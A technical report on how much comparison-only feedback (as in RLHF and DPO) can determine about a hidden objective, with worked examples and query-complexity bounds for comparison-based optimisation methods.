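# What training from comparisons alone can guarantee about the learned objective

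## Comparisons, hidden objectives and what a guarantee states

Comparison-based optimisation is the search for a good option using only information about which of two options is better, not how good either one is. Its best-known use is training chatbots on human preferences. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks one, and the developer adjusts the model to write more answers like those people pick. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) notes that people often compare two designs more reliably than they score either one. But a single choice carries at most one bit of information, and the developer wants a model that does well by a standard nobody has managed to write down. This report is about how much of that standard the choices can determine.

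We call the standard, which nobody observes directly, the intended objective. It appears as a cost f to be minimised in papers on optimisation, and as a utility or reward u to be maximised in papers on language models. The two differ only in sign, u = −f, so option a is better than option b exactly when f(a) < f(b), or equivalently u(a) > u(b).

An eye test is a simple example of the set-up, and *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) uses it as a motivating case. The optician wants the lens that gives the least blur, so the cost f is the blur the patient sees. Neither the optician nor the patient can give f a numerical value, but the patient can compare two lenses and say which is better. The patient is therefore a comparison oracle, a source that reports only which of two options is better.

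Comparisons can tire patients, and paid labelers cost money, so theorists study query complexity, the number of comparisons a method needs to reach a stated accuracy on every objective in a stated class. Jamieson and colleagues, for instance, studied smooth, bowl-shaped costs with a single lowest point and bounded how far above the minimum a method's final choice can lie, on average, after T comparisons. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) notes that two values of the objective determine the answer to one comparison. Therefore, if a task needs at least N values, it needs at least N/2 comparisons.

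### Three models of error

Judges make mistakes, and most of what one can prove depends on how they make them. Write C(a, b) = 1 when the oracle reports that a is better and C(a, b) = −1 when it reports b. The correct answer is then the sign of f(b) − f(a). Call the distance between the two costs, |f(a) − f(b)|, the gap. For two options of unequal cost, Chen and colleagues set out three standard models:

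- Exact comparisons: P(correct) = 1.
- Bounded-error comparisons: P(correct) ≥ p, for some fixed p > ½.
- Gap-dependent comparisons: P(correct) = ½ + Φ(gap), where Φ is a smooth function that is zero at zero and climbs from there.

A bounded-error judge is like a patient comparing lenses who occasionally mishears the optician's question. The mistakes don't depend on how similar the lenses are, and the optician can remove nearly all of them by repeating the question and taking the majority answer, provided the repeats are independent. A gap-dependent judge, whose comparisons Chen and colleagues call "smooth", is more like a real patient, who chooses almost at random between nearly identical lenses and rarely prefers a much worse one.

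Bounded-error comparisons come with an inequality and gap-dependent ones with an equation, and a good deal hangs on that. Jamieson and colleagues worked with a condition that covers both kinds of judge:

P(correct) ≥ ½ + min{δ₀, μ · gap^(κ−1)}

Here δ₀ and μ are positive constants and κ is at least 1. With κ = 1, the gap drops out and the condition is the bounded-error model. With κ above 1, the judge may become less reliable as the gap shrinks. In both cases the condition only sets a lower bound on the judge's accuracy, so a judge who never errs also satisfies it. The condition can therefore support a claim about how fast a search goes, but the size of a gap can't be inferred from the frequency of the answers unless the probability of a correct answer varies with the gap, as it does in the third model.

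The rule that turns a difference in value into a probability of winning is the link function. In utilities, the probability that a beats b is F(u(a) − u(b)), where F(t) = ½ + Φ(t). One classical choice, due to Thurstone, supposes that the judge perceives each option's value with some bell-shaped noise added and reports whichever looks better at that moment. The other, the Bradley–Terry model, uses the logistic curve:

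P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

A utility difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Each extra unit of utility multiplies a's odds of winning by e, about 2.7, so a difference of 3 gives odds of roughly 20 to 1. The curve flattens quickly after that, and a difference of 6 is hard to tell from a difference of 8 without a great many answers. The unit is a convention, and Chen and colleagues keep a constant in the exponent that rescales it.

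### How RLHF and DPO use the answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought the Bradley–Terry model into the training of language models. It trains a policy, the rule that gives the model's probability of choosing each response to each prompt. The version used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), has three steps.

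1. Labelers write model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate them. The result serves as the reference policy, π₀.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers rank between four and nine of the model's responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The developers fit a reward model r, a function that gives each response a score, to these pairs.
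3. The developers train the policy π by reinforcement learning to write responses that score well, with a penalty for straying from π₀.

The second step minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where x is the prompt, y the response that the labeler preferred, z the one the labeler turned down, and σ the logistic curve:

−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model read backwards: find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the reward model places the preferred response 3 points ahead, the pair adds about 0.05 to the loss. If it places that response 3 points behind, the pair adds 3.05. The third step then maximises

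average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Some methods replace this KL penalty with a KL constraint, a fixed limit on the divergence.

Ouyang and colleagues report that any two of their labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Each labeler could still pick the better response more often than that, because two people who independently do so with probability 0.84 agree 0.84² + 0.16² of the time, which is also about 73%. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether labelers disagreed through carelessness or because they wanted different things from a response, and the theory treats those two cases very differently.

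Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the third step of RLHF: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for r gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is awkward to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. That leaves two steps: collect labelled pairs, usually sampled from the reference policy, and then adjust π to minimise the average of

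−log σ(β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] − β log[π(z | x)/π₀(z | x)])

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of the scores. Each update is meant to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. Only the relative probability enters the loss, so the preferred response can become less likely during training, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so it rests on the same assumption about how judges err.

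### Where comparisons still supply the reward

Pairwise preferences were the obvious source of reward for a chatbot in 2022, but by 2026 they were one of several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three sources: human feedback; verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, mostly in mathematics and coding; and rubrics, where a language model marks a response against explicit criteria and combines the marks into a score. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) credit verifiable rewards with the greatest advances in reasoning and tool use, and say that RLHF and its variants are the dominant method for instruction-following and safety training.

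The Chinese company StepFun used all of these in one model. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), rule-based checkers score logic, code and instruction following, a model-based verifier scores science questions, and a rubric-based judge scores research reports. For tasks that nobody can check, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the developers convert its confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate. They trained that reward model on comparisons between pairs of responses, using essentially the loss given above.

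DeepSeek moved further from the 2022 recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company replaced conventional scalar reward models, which need heavy human annotation, with rubric-guided data and a model that judges responses by reasoning about them. The new approach used a small set of human annotations. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from rubrics as "increasingly becoming the default recipe" for open-ended tasks. That may be right as a trend, but developers still use preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks that paid crowd workers do to improve its models. Researchers also still fit reward models to labelled pairs; *RRC* (2026) used 40,500 pairs for open-ended tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested mixtures in which a checker scores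 the mathematics prompts and a reward model scores the chat.

Theorems about comparisons therefore apply to the open-ended part of training, where responses are assessed on whether they are helpful, well judged or well written. They have little relevance to a coding task with a test suite. At least formally, they don't cover rubrics either, because a rubric produces a grade rather than a comparison.

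### Four kinds of guarantee

A paper that offers a guarantee for learning from comparisons may be claiming any of four things:

1. Near-best option: the option that the method returns is close to the best one.
2. Right ordering: for any two options, the method knows which is better.
3. Right sizes: the method also knows by how much, so that its scores reproduce the differences in u.
4. Good policy: the policy that comes out of training achieves a high average utility by the intended objective.

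An objective that gets the sizes of the differences between options right also ranks the options correctly, and a correct ranking identifies the best option. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, an optician can find the right lens without learning which of two poor lenses is worse, because the optician never needed to compare them. Jamieson and colleagues measure closeness to the best option by the difference in f, but the patient's answers don't show the scale of f. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, avoid this problem by measuring distance between the options themselves. They use the distance from the best point to the set of points that the judge would rank level with the current one.

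Exact comparisons can show how options are ordered (ordinal information) but not the sizes of their costs (cardinal information). In an example from Chen and colleagues, one cost function is f(a) = a and another is f(a) = 2a, where a is a single number. Every exact comparison gives the same result under both, so no method can tell whether the slope is 1 or 2, however many comparisons it uses.

Even a correct ordering of the responses to each prompt does not guarantee a good policy, because the judge compares responses while training has to choose one policy for every prompt. If a model could choose separately for each prompt, the ordering would be enough, since the model could always give the top response. Zhao and colleagues assume, more realistically, that it cannot. They treat a pretrained model as having a fixed set of ways of answering and a limited ability to tell which one suits a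 given prompt. They prove that for any such model and any training algorithm, there is some utility for which the policy falls short of the best achievable average, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The best average exceeds the policy's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of ways of answering. This is a worst-case result and does not show that a typical model falls so far short.

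Learning the correct sizes of reward differences would help, but it would not guarantee that the policy always gives the better response. Suppose that the reward model is perfect and that there are only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards that differ by 1. If β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference policy, is 1, the optimal policy that Rafailov and colleagues start from gives the better response a probability of 0.73, so it still writes the worse one more than a quarter of the time. Cutting β to 0.1 reduces that to about once in 22,000. But a small β also lets the policy drift towards responses unlike any that the labelers compared, where the reward model's scores may be wrong. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a main reason for the penalty.

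## What an ordering leaves undetermined

Doubling a cost function leaves every comparison the same, and so do many less obvious changes. Suppose we replace the cost function f with g(x) = φ(f(x)), where φ is any strictly increasing function, meaning that φ(s) < φ(t) whenever s < t. Then g(a) < g(b) exactly when f(a) < f(b), so an exact judge makes every comparison the same way under g as under f. Replacing f with g in this way is called an order-preserving transformation.

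Scheinberg and Xiong also prove the converse, that if two functions f and g agree on every comparison, then each is a strictly increasing function of the other. Options that tie under f also tie under g, so each value of f corresponds to a single value of g, and higher values of f correspond to higher values of g. The order-preserving transformations are therefore the only changes to f that exact comparisons cannot detect.

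However a method chooses its questions, it returns the same option under f and g. It chooses its first question before it has any answers, so that question is the same under both. The answer is also the same, so the second question is too, and so on until the method returns an option. If the method draws random numbers, the argument holds for each sequence of draws. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) makes this point about a family of random searches, and adds that pattern search and the Nelder–Mead method, two long-established gradient-free optimisation methods, have the same property.

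### Three costs with one ordering

Scheinberg and Xiong give an example with three costs on a plane. Write r for a point's distance from the origin, which is the best option under all three:

- f₁ = r
- f₂ = log(r + 1)
- f₃ = log(r + 1) when r ≤ 1, and r when r > 1

The first is convex, meaning that a straight line joining two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The second flattens out as r grows, so it is not convex. The third matches the second up to r = 1 and then jumps from 0.69 to 1, so it is not continuous. But all three depend only on r and increase with it, so in every comparison the judge prefers the point nearer the origin.

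| Distance r | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.61 | 4.00 |

A developer cannot determine from any number of exact comparisons how much more a move from distance 4 to distance 1 is worth than a move from distance 1 to distance 0.5. The first move is worth 6 times as much as the second under f₁, about 3 times as much under f₂ and about 11 times as much under f₃.

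### What survives a transformation

Some properties of f depend only on the ordering, or very nearly so:

- The best options. A strictly increasing φ has its lowest output at its lowest input, so the same points minimise f and φ(f).
- The sets of equally good options, or level sets. Two options tie under φ(f) exactly when they tie under f. If f were height on a map, the transformation would relabel the contour lines without moving them.
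- The direction of the gradient. The gradient ∇f points the way f rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. By the chain rule, the gradient of φ(f) is φ′(f) · ∇f, which points the same way wherever φ′ is positive.
- Quasi-convexity. A function is quasi-convex if f(λx + (1−λ)y) ≤ max{f(x), f(y)} for all x and y and every λ between 0 and 1. In words, no option on the straight line between two others is worse than the worse of those two. That is a statement about comparisons alone.

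The condition on φ′ matters because comparisons can't determine whether a gradient is zero. The costs t and t³ put the points of a line in the same order, but at t = 0 the slope of t³ is zero and the slope of t is not. Scheinberg and Xiong avoid the problem by using the normal direction, which is perpendicular to the level set and points towards worse options. This direction is the same for both costs, even at t = 0.

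### What the ordering does not fix

The table shows that values and the sizes of gaps can change. The length of the gradient can change too, because the chain rule multiplies it by φ′, which may be any positive number. This matters in practice because, as *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* points out, the standard accelerated methods scale their steps by that length. Convexity can also be lost, since f₁ is convex and f₂ is not. So can smoothness, which for optimisation theorists usually means a limit on how fast the gradient changes, since f₃ has a jump where f₂ has none.

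When only the ordering is known, what remains of convexity is a weaker property, quasi-convexity. Golovin, Karro and colleagues (2019) note in *Gradientless Descent* that every order-preserving transformation of a convex function is quasi-convex. The converse is false, even for smooth functions. Krylov's examples in *A note on quasi-convex functions* (2017) include u = z/x + z/y for positive x, y and z, which is quasi-convex but cannot be made convex by any smooth transformation with positive slope, even in a small neighbourhood of a single point.

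A simpler function has the same defect. A shopper ranks packets by price per kilo, z/x, where z is the price and x the weight. On a graph of price against weight, the level sets are straight lines fanning out from the origin. Price per kilo is constant along each line, but its gradient shrinks with distance from the origin because the lines spread apart. A convex function's gradient must be constant along any line where the function is constant, so price per kilo isn't convex. Assigning different values to the lines doesn't help, because they still spread apart. A theorem that assumes a hidden convex cost therefore doesn't apply to this shopper's choices, even though they are consistent.

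### When the missing sizes matter

Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on how the developer uses the learned reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test, under which the data are sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits them leads to the same outcome. By this test, an ordering is enough for picking the best item from a fixed list but not for choosing between gambles.

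In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a safe action earns 0 and a risky action earns either a prize or −10, with equal probability. A judge who compares outcomes ranks any positive prize first, the safe result second and the loss last. But the risky action has the higher average only if the prize exceeds 10. It averages −4.5 with a prize of 1 and 45 with a prize of 100, so the judge's ranking doesn't determine which action is better on average.

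A judge who compared gambles by their average reward would reveal more than one who only ranked outcomes. Skalse and colleagues cite the classical result that such comparisons determine the values of outcomes except for the choice of zero point and unit.

Knowing how the objective is built can also settle some of what an ordering leaves undetermined. Skalse and colleagues study exact comparisons between sequences of steps, where a sequence's value is the sum of its steps' rewards, with later rewards discounted. Suppose that one kind of step earns 1 and another earns 3. Lowering the 3 to 1.5 keeps single steps in the same order, but two steps of the first kind now beat one of the second, at least if later rewards are discounted only slightly. The comparisons therefore rule out that change. In some environments, the comparisons determine the rewards up to an overall scale, except for steps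 that can't occur. In others, they permit every order-preserving transformation of the rewards that keeps zero at zero.

### Adding a known penalty

Developers often want to minimise the intended cost f plus a penalty of their own. RLHF adds a KL penalty, for instance, and optimisation theorists add a small quadratic term to make a flat cost easier to minimise. For every positive c, f and cf give the same comparisons, but adding the same penalty to both generally makes their comparisons differ, even though the developer knows the penalty exactly.

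Let f(x) = (x − 3)², with penalty x². The judge compares options by f alone. The total is (x − 3)² + x², whose slope is zero at x = 1.5. Now replace f by cf. The slope of the total is 2c(x − 3) + 2x, so the minimum moves to

x = 3c / (1 + c)

The optimum is 1 when c = ½, 2 when c = 2, and 2.7 when c = 9. A suitable c can put the optimum anywhere strictly between 0 and 3, but the judge gives the same answers for all these values of c.

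An ordering isn't enough to compare even two totals. For options 1 and 2, the judge reports that 2 is better, and the developer knows that its penalty is higher by 3. The option with the lower total wins. If c = 1, the totals tie at 5. If c = 2, they are 9 and 6, so option 2 wins. If c = ½, they are 3 and 4.5, so option 1 wins. The developer needs to know whether the improvement in f is worth more than 3, and an ordering doesn't contain that information.

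One remedy is to have the judge compare the totals, so that the judge makes the trade-off. Another is to replace the penalty with a fixed limit. If x may not exceed 1, the best permitted option is x = 1 for every c, because it depends only on how the permitted options are ordered. This works because the judge ranks the same options that the developer chooses between. The same reasoning doesn't directly apply to a KL constraint on a language model, where people rank single responses but the developer chooses a policy that mixes many of them, which is a gamble like the one above.

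### What "nearly optimal" can mean

Optimisation guarantees usually take the form f(x) − f* ≤ ε, where f* is the lowest possible cost. This bound depends on the scale of f, which comparisons do not determine. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* therefore measures ε relative to LR², where L limits how fast the gradient changes and R bounds the initial distance from a best point. Multiplying f by c also multiplies L by c, so the relative accuracy does not change.

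That corrects for scale, but not for nonlinear transformations of f. A search that moves from distance 100 to distance 10 from the origin reduces the excess over the minimum value by 90% under f₁ but only 48% under f₂. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) observes that a transformation can make the gain in value from a given step arbitrarily large or small. It therefore measures progress by the volume of the set of better points, which depends only on the ordering and the space of options.

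Scheinberg and Xiong's distance-based measure, mentioned earlier, is the level-set optimality gap:

Δ(x) = the shortest distance from a best option to any option that ties with x

Suppose the cost is x² + 100y², whose level sets are long, thin ellipses around the origin. The point (10, 0) has cost 100 and lies 10 units from the optimum. The point (0, 1) has the same cost but lies only 1 unit from the optimum. Because the judge regards the two points as equally good, the gap at (10, 0) is 1.

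The second measure is the regularity radius. At a point x, it is the largest radius for which two balls of that radius can touch the level set at x, one lying wholly among the options at least as good as x and the other wholly on the other side. It is large where the level set is nearly flat and small where it bends sharply. At (10, 0), where the ellipse bends most sharply, it is 0.1.

Level sets tend to shrink and curve more tightly near an optimum, so a small radius can indicate progress, as a small gradient does when the method can measure one. But a level set can also bend sharply far from the best option. Scheinberg and Xiong rule this out with a growth condition, which requires the radius to be at least the smaller of γ₁ · Δ(x) and γ₂, for some positive constants γ₁ and γ₂. Convex quadratic functions satisfy this condition. For the ellipses above, γ₁ = 0.1, and the point (10, 0) meets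 the condition with equality.

### A guarantee with no cost function in it

With these measures, Scheinberg and Xiong prove a guarantee that never mentions f. It needs the following:

- The judge is exact, reports ties and is consistent, so that if a is at least as good as b and b at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.
- For every x, the options at least as good as x form a convex set. This is quasi-convexity again.
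- Away from the optimum, ties occur only along boundaries, never across a whole region.
- The regularity radius is positive at every non-optimal option, and the growth condition holds. A cost such as |x| + |y| fails here, because its level sets are diamonds with sharp corners.
- The permitted options themselves form a closed convex set.

The method estimates the normal direction by comparing the current point with nearby points, takes a step of fixed length in the opposite direction, and keeps the best point so far. If d is the number of dimensions and D is the distance from the starting point to the nearest best option, the method reduces the level-set gap to ε in about dD²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With the given settings, reducing the gap to a tenth of D in ten dimensions takes 600 steps and at most 98,400 comparisons. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.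 If the growth condition fails, the theorem guarantees only that either the gap is small or the method returns a point at least as good as some visited point with a small regularity radius.

The number of steps is hard to reduce. Scheinberg and Xiong construct a case in which no method that builds its steps from K normal directions can guarantee a gap below 3D/(4√(K + 1)) when the number of dimensions exceeds K. Other kinds of methods can do better at high accuracy. Cutting-plane methods, for example, use each normal direction to rule out a half-space of options. They need about d² comparisons times logarithmic factors, but their computing and memory requirements grow quickly with d. The minimum number of comparisons needed in general is an open question.

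### Is it better to assume a hidden cost?

Most papers on comparisons assume that the answers come from a hidden convex function f, and they bound f(x) − f*. This assumption allows faster methods and gives a useful guarantee in the units of f. But comparisons can't confirm that f is the intended objective. At most, they are consistent with some convex function that ranks the points in the same order.

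Golovin and colleagues consider every function with the same ordering as f, and define the condition number Q as the smallest achievable ratio of greatest to least curvature among them. For x² + 100y², Q is 100. Their method gets within distance ε of the best option after about dQ · log(D/ε) evaluations, up to further logarithmic factors. The bound holds for every order-preserving transformation of f, because neither Q nor the distance changes. It still requires that some well-behaved function has the same ordering as f, so it doesn't cover the price-per-kilo shopper.

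Dropping f doesn't guarantee anything about the intended cost either. Suppose the intended cost is 0 at the origin and 1 + r everywhere else. It has the same ordering as f₁, so a method might return a point with r = 0.01, which looks excellent by either approach even though its excess cost is 1.01. To rule such cases out, a developer needs knowledge of f that the comparisons can't supply, such as a bound M on how much f changes per unit of distance. Then f(x) − f* ≤ M · Δ(x). Scheinberg and Xiong use this inequality, with M = 1, to prove their lower bound.

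Function-free bounds also depend on how we measure distance between options. Stretching one coordinate can change the level-set gap, even though every comparison stays the same. This is a small problem for lenses, whose powers have a standard unit, but a larger one for chatbot responses, which have no obvious distance between them. The dD²/ε² bound therefore doesn't apply directly to people ranking pieces of text.

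With exact comparisons, the function-free approach still seems more faithful, since its assumptions and conclusions both concern what the ordering can determine. A hidden f is worth assuming when a developer has independent reasons to trust its scale, or when the judge's errors depend on it. Scheinberg and Xiong's approach extends by majority vote to judges with bounded error, but not to judges whose errors depend on the gap in f.

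## How many exact comparisons it takes to find an optimum

Suppose an optician must choose one lens power between −8 and +8 dioptres, and the patient's blur falls steadily up to the best power and rises steadily beyond it. The optician compares a lens of power 0 with one that is slightly stronger. If the patient prefers the stronger lens, the best power is above 0, and the optician can discard the lower half of the range. The optician then makes the same comparison at +4, then at +2 or +6, and each answer halves the remaining range. Six answers narrow the range from 16 dioptres to a quarter of a dioptre, the usual step between lenses.

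This is line search by bisection. Shrinking a range of width W to width w takes about log₂(W/w) comparisons, so ten times the precision takes only three or four more. Bisection needs an exact judge because it compares nearly identical lenses, which a real patient can't tell apart. The optician could instead compare lenses 38% and 62% of the way along the range. If the patient prefers the weaker one, the best power can't lie above the stronger one, so the optician can discard the top 38% of the range. This method takes nine answers instead of six, but the early comparisons are between clearly different lenses.

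### Finding the downhill direction

Most problems have more than one setting to adjust. Jamieson and colleagues dealt with this by running line searches along randomly chosen coordinates. The methods below first compare nearby points to work out which direction is downhill.

For a smooth cost f, a short step of length h in some direction changes f by h times the slope in that direction, with an error of at most Lh²/2, where L limits how fast the gradient changes. When h is small, the slope term dominates unless the slope is almost zero. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this exact in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*. With h = 2t/L for some small tolerance t, the slope is at least −t if the judge finds the new point worse, and at most t if the judge finds it better. One comparison therefore gives the sign of the slope, except when the slope is within t of zero.

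Zhang and Li built a routine for finding the whole gradient direction out of these sign tests, in a 2024 note that Tao and colleagues later absorbed into their paper. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, which Richtárik and Mahran released in November 2026, has a version with an explicit count. In d dimensions it works as follows:

1. Test a small step along each axis. This gives the sign of every component of the gradient and takes d comparisons.
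2. Find a component of nearly the largest size by a knockout tournament, which takes d − 1 comparisons. To match two components, step in a direction where one pushes f up and the other pushes it down. The answer shows which is stronger.
3. For each remaining component, find its ratio to the winner by bisection, starting from the range −2 to 2.
4. Rescale the resulting vector to length one.

Suppose the gradient is (3, −5). Two sign tests show that the first component is positive and the second is negative. A step along (−1, −1) has slope −3 + 5 = 2, so it goes uphill, which means the second component is larger in magnitude. To find the ratio of the two magnitudes, the routine tests steps along (1, b), where the slope is 3 − 5b. This is positive exactly when b is below 0.6. Tests at b = 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.75 place the ratio between 0.5 and 0.75. After these seven comparisons, the routine takes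 the midpoint and gets the direction (0.625, −1), about one degree from the gradient's true direction.

To bring the estimated unit vector within a distance η of the true one, the routine needs

2d − 1 + (d − 1) · ⌈log₂(8√d/η)⌉

comparisons, or about d log(d/η). For d = 100 and η = 0.01 that is 1,486. A program that could read off exact values of f would need about 101 to estimate the gradient, one at the current point and one along each axis. At this accuracy, replacing values with comparisons multiplies the cost by about 15.

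No routine can do much better. There are roughly (1/η)^(d−1) directions that differ from one another by η or more, and one answer can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates, so any method needs on the order of d log(1/η) comparisons. Tao and colleagues prove this bound, as do Scheinberg and Xiong. Tao and colleagues also give a randomised test for checking a direction, which distinguishes one within η of the true direction from one more than 2η away. The test uses 3,516 comparisons in every dimension, so checking a direction takes fewer comparisons than finding one only when there are a few hundred dimensions or more.

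Scheinberg and Xiong estimate the direction without assuming a cost function. In each of d − 1 planes, they bisect a circle of directions to find one that runs along the level set. The normal is the one direction perpendicular to all of these. They count 1,585 comparisons for the same example. Their method also tolerates steps about d times as large as Zhang and Li's. Even so, the compared points in this example are only about 0.0001 of a regularity radius apart, which would make them hard for a human to judge.

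None of these routines requires f to be convex. For example, *On quasi-convex smooth optimization problems by a comparison oracle* (2024) applies Zhang and Li's routine to quasi-convex functions.

### Three ways to use the directions

The direction shows which way to go but not how far. To count the comparisons needed to reach an optimum, suppose that f is convex and that the search starts within distance R of a best point x*. The aim is a point whose excess cost, f(x) − f(x*), is at most ε. All the counts depend on one number:

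A = LR²/ε

A smooth cost exceeds its minimum by at most LR²/2 at the start, so when A = 400, the search must cut the largest possible initial excess by a factor of 200.

The simplest approach is normalised descent, which takes steps of a fixed length s in the estimated downhill direction. With s = √(2ε/L), every point within s of x* has excess cost at most ε. If the current point x has excess cost above ε, then the point at distance s from x* in the direction of the gradient at x has lower cost than x. For a convex cost, every point with lower cost than x lies on the downhill side of x, so x* must lie more than s downhill. A downhill step of length s then reduces the squared distance to x* by more than s². The squared distance starts at no more than R², so the search reaches a point with excess cost at most ε within R²/s² = A/2 steps. Each step takes about d comparisons, ignoring logarithms,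 so the search takes about dA in total.

Cutting-plane methods can need fewer comparisons at high accuracy. Each cut through the centre of gravity of the remaining region removes at least 37% of its volume. In d dimensions, the volume has to shrink by a factor of about (2√A)^d, so the number of cuts grows like d log A. With about d comparisons per cut, the total is about d², and accuracy barely affects it.

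Zhang and Li proved both of these rates. They also asked whether an accelerated method, which needs about √A steps instead of A, could work with only comparisons. The previous section described two obstacles. Standard accelerated methods need the gradient's length, and the usual way to extend them from strongly convex to merely convex functions is to add a known penalty to f. Richtárik and Mahran found a method that avoids both problems.

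| Method | Comparisons, without constants or logarithms | d = 100, A = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised descent | dA | 40,000 |
| Cutting planes | d² | 10,000 |
| Accelerated method | d√A | 2,000 |

### How the accelerated method works

The exact version of the method assumes that unit gradients and best points along lines and in planes are available without error. It starts at x₀ with an empty memory, m₀ = 0. In round k, it does the following:

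1. Find the unit gradient n_k at the current point x_k and add it to the memory: m_{k+1} = m_k + n_k.
2. Find the best point p on the line running downhill from x_k.
3. Find the best point in the plane through x₀ that contains p and the direction m_{k+1}. This is x_{k+1}.

Nothing here depends on the gradient's length, although the proof does use it. Write G_k for that length and E_k for the excess cost at x_k. The search line in step 2 includes the ordinary gradient step of length G_k/L, which lowers a smooth cost by at least G_k²/(2L). The plane search can only improve on that, so

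E_k − E_{k+1} ≥ G_k²/(2L)

Since x_k is the best point in its plane, f has zero slope there in every direction within the plane. Two of those directions are the memory m_k and the line from x₀ to x_k, so the gradient at x_k is perpendicular to both. Each round therefore adds a unit gradient perpendicular to the current memory, and by Pythagoras the memory has length √K after K rounds. Its length would be K if all the gradients pointed the same way.

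By convexity, E_k is at most the gradient at x_k multiplied (as a dot product) by x_k − x*. The gradient is perpendicular to x_k − x₀, so x₀ can replace x_k in that product. Dividing by G_k and adding up the K rounds gives

sum of E_k/G_k ≤ m_K · (x₀ − x*) ≤ R√K

If the search were making little progress, its gradients would have to be short, and the ratios E_k/G_k would be large. The bound R√K limits how large they can be. To see how much progress this forces, let t_k = (E_k − E_{k+1})/E_k². The progress inequality makes each ratio at least 1/√(2L·t_k). The t_k add up to no more than 1/E_K, because each is at most 1/E_{k+1} − 1/E_k. For a given total, the sum of the terms 1/√t_k is smallest when all the t_k are equal, and so

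K√(K·E_K) / √(2L) ≤ sum of E_k/G_k ≤ R√K

Rearranging gives E_K ≤ 2LR²/K². About √(2A) rounds are therefore enough, which for A = 400 is 29.

With real comparisons, all three steps are inexact. Richtárik and Mahran replace the unit gradients with estimates from the routine above, search lines by bisection, and search planes with a two-dimensional cutting-plane method. A point that is only nearly best in its plane need not have a perpendicular gradient. They fix this by searching a very large disc, more than 16K times as wide as R, because a point that is nearly best over a large disc must have almost no slope within it. After each search, the method compares the new point with the old one and keeps the better. The comparison version runs for 10√A rounds, about seven times as many as the exact one, and uses on the order of

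√A · [d log(2dA) + log²(2A)]

comparisons. The method cannot tell when it has arrived, so it always runs to the end. It also needs R and A in advance. *LongTails* (2026), an automated research framework for optimisation, produced a method with a very similar bound at about the same time, according to Richtárik and Mahran.

### What the constants do to the ranking

At d = 100 and A = 400, including the constants and logarithms reverses the order of the three methods. Richtárik and Mahran's explicit budgets are about 22.8 million comparisons for the accelerated method and 2.4 million for cutting planes. About 98% of the accelerated method's comparisons are for plane searches, whose permitted error is only about 5 · 10⁻²³ of LR² even at A = 100. Normalised descent needs only about 370,000 comparisons. By the argument above, it takes 200 steps with exact directions, or 222 if each direction has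 an error of 0.0035, and each step takes about 1,700 comparisons.

The accelerated method is worth using when d and A are both large. At A = 1,000,000, it estimates 10,000 directions, while normalised descent may need 500,000. In high dimensions, these estimates use most of the comparisons. The d√A rate is best read as describing how the number of comparisons grows with d and A, and it isn't useful for problems with only a few parameters, such as an optician setting a few dials.

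### Why exact values would not help much

Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, studied methods that can read the exact value of f at any point. They proved that even a randomised method with unlimited precision and free computation needs at least

(d/4096) · min{d, √A}

values to reach accuracy ε with probability two-thirds on every smooth convex cost, provided A is at least 32.

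The hard cases are bowl-shaped quadratics whose shape depends on an unknown d-by-d matrix. Each value of f gives one measurement of that matrix. Finding the minimum requires a good estimate of the matrix's inverse in a particular direction, and a few measurements leave that inverse too uncertain. The bound stops growing at about d² because (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 values, or 5,151 when d = 100, are enough to determine a quadratic completely.

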